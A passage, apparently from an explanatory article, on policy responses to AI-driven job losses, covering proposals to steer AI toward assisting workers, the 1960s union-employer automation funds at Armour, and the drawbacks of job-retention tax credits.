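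Leibenluft proposes that governments encourage AI that helps workers do their jobs, remove tax incentives to replace them, and strengthen workers' bargaining power. He points to the "automation funds" that American unions and employers set up in the 1960s. At the meatpacking company Armour, union and company representatives and outside experts ran a fund that offered both retraining and help relocating, and they changed its methods when early efforts failed. The funds reduced the harm from job losses but did not eliminate it.

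This criticism is strongest against proposals that offer only retraining. Governments have less evidence on how to steer AI towards helping workers than on training, and preventing job losses has drawbacks too. Anthropic warns that tax credits for keeping staff can prop up unproductive firms and invite fraud. Leibenluft himself expects some people will lose their jobs whatever governments do, and they will still need an income and a way back into work.
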